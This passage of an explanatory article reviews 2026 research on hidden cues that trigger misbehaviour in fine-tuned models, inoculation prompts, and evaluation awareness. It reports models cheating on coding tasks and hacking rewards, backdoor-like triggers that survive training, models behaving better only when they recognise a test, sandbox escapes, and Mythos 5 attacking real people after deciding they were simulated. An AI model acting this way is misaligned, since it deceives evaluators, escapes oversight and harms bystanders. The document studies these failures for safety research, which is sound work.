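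The earlier result with insecure code presented as course material now looks less reassuring for the same reason. GPT-4.1 trained on that version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But with an educational framing similar to the training prompts, its rate of misaligned answers averaged 7.1% over seven training runs. GPT-4o's rate was 0.3%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

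In the most extreme case, GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocuous questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. All 90 questions asked for replies in an unusual format. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. One of the ten models inoculated this way did not improve, and they excluded it. Most of the others almost never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so nearly every time with it.

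An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character also sometimes produced the Hitler persona. So did a request to be funny when role-playing, in anywhere from none to 90% of answers, depending on the model. These models had evidently learned to respond more to some of the instruction's words than to its meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the persona returned only when the wording was very close to the original.

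This is the clearest case of relocation in these experiments, because the behaviour became more frequent with the instruction than it had been without inoculation. However, the behaviour was a claim about the model's name, and the rate of misaligned answers changed much less. That rate was 11% without inoculation and 6% with it, rising to 13% when the inoculation prompt was present.

### Making the trigger weaker

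A model has less to learn from training data it would have written anyway, so such data should leave a weaker trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 trivia questions and deliberately wrong answers, under an instruction that asked for wrong answers. The figures below show how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

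| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

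Using GPT-4.1's own answers halved the rate and removed the effect of merely similar instructions. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a related test, but not Qwen3-32B.

Dubiński and colleagues propose that written reasoning helps because it explains the wrong answer as something the user asked for. Their results only partly support this. Most of the fall in the rate of misbehaviour occurred without the reasoning. Training on data that kept only empty markers where the reasoning had been lowered the rate from 18.4% to 6.3%, and including the reasoning lowered it by another three points. The format, or some difference in answers that a model writes after reasoning, may matter more than the explanation.

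Commercial reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, usually including its reasoning, so the trigger may be weaker than in most of these experiments. Reward hacking may also be easier to inoculate against than insecure code, if models associate it less strongly with malice. The group tested neither possibility, because it used only supervised fine-tuning. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation with reinforcement learning on the smaller Olmo model, but the results were unclear. On two of the tests, runs with inoculation prompts produced the most misbehaviour.

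### How much harm is left, and who would find it?

Dubiński and colleagues report that all three remedies often eliminate misbehaviour on standard tests and can also lower its rate when a cue is present, so the remedies may still be worth using. But the remaining misbehaviour is harder to see, and a developer who relies on standard tests may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone. They also stress that when the cue is present, the model still gives harmful advice, lies and endorses extreme views on many subjects.

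The risk depends on how often the cue appears. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 resembles the code template, and the model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of those prompts and to no others. A developer who tests 800 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use has a 16% chance of seeing any misaligned answers. A service that handles a million prompts a day would produce about 223 misaligned answers a day.

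A developer who knows which training examples were bad can write test prompts that resemble them. Without that knowledge, the developer will find it very hard to guess the cue that triggers the misbehaviour, as the fish recipes and the role-playing instructions show. Dubiński and colleagues suggest making standard tests as broad as possible, or using tools that draw on the structure of the training data to search for odd behaviour. They don't know whether broader tests would reliably catch unknown cues.

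Removing a conditional behaviour can be difficult even when developers know about it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a chosen trigger, and in some conditions the behaviour survived SFT, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. But a habit that a model picks up by accident may be weaker than one trained in on purpose.

### Can a model behave well only because it recognises the test?

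A safety test is also a context, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. This problem has grown as models have become better at noticing tests.

Anthropic's latest models illustrate how hard it is to tell whether safety training has removed misbehaviour or confined it to some contexts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape isolated test environments (*sandboxes*) in controlled tests. This finding is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model recognised those tests.

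A high rate of recognition limits what a low rate of misbehaviour can tell us. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't, and it suspects one 95% of the time. The measured rate would be

```
0.95 · 2%  +  0.05 · 30%  =  3.4%
```

A model that misbehaves 3.4% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, would produce the same result. The clearest difference would be in the 50 scenarios out of 1,000 where the model doesn't suspect a test. This model would fail about two of them, and the other would fail about 15.

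Researchers therefore need to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's published assessment contains almost no information about the size of this effect. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found cases where awareness of a test influenced a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the assessment includes no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

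A more direct method is to tell the model about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a coding task designed to tempt models to cheat. Telling the models, in one added sentence, that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with weak scoring, which suggests that its good results on obvious temptations overstate its honesty. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used one task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

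Golechha and colleagues had seen a hint of the same effect in an Olmo model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model that it was in a test reduced misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. They were not confident in this result either, because the differences were small and they tested only two models.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long agent tasks in which the model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Telling the model that the task was a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence mentioned both a test and what it measured.

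The same study compared test results with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and push past a restriction that it would respect in real work. So recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. Harder decisions in the tests would produce the same gap, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the two sets of decisions.

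A model can also excuse harmful actions by reasoning that it is in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

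Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises the test, because it may depend on the model knowing it is being tested. Observing real use avoids part of this problem. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But monitoring may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.
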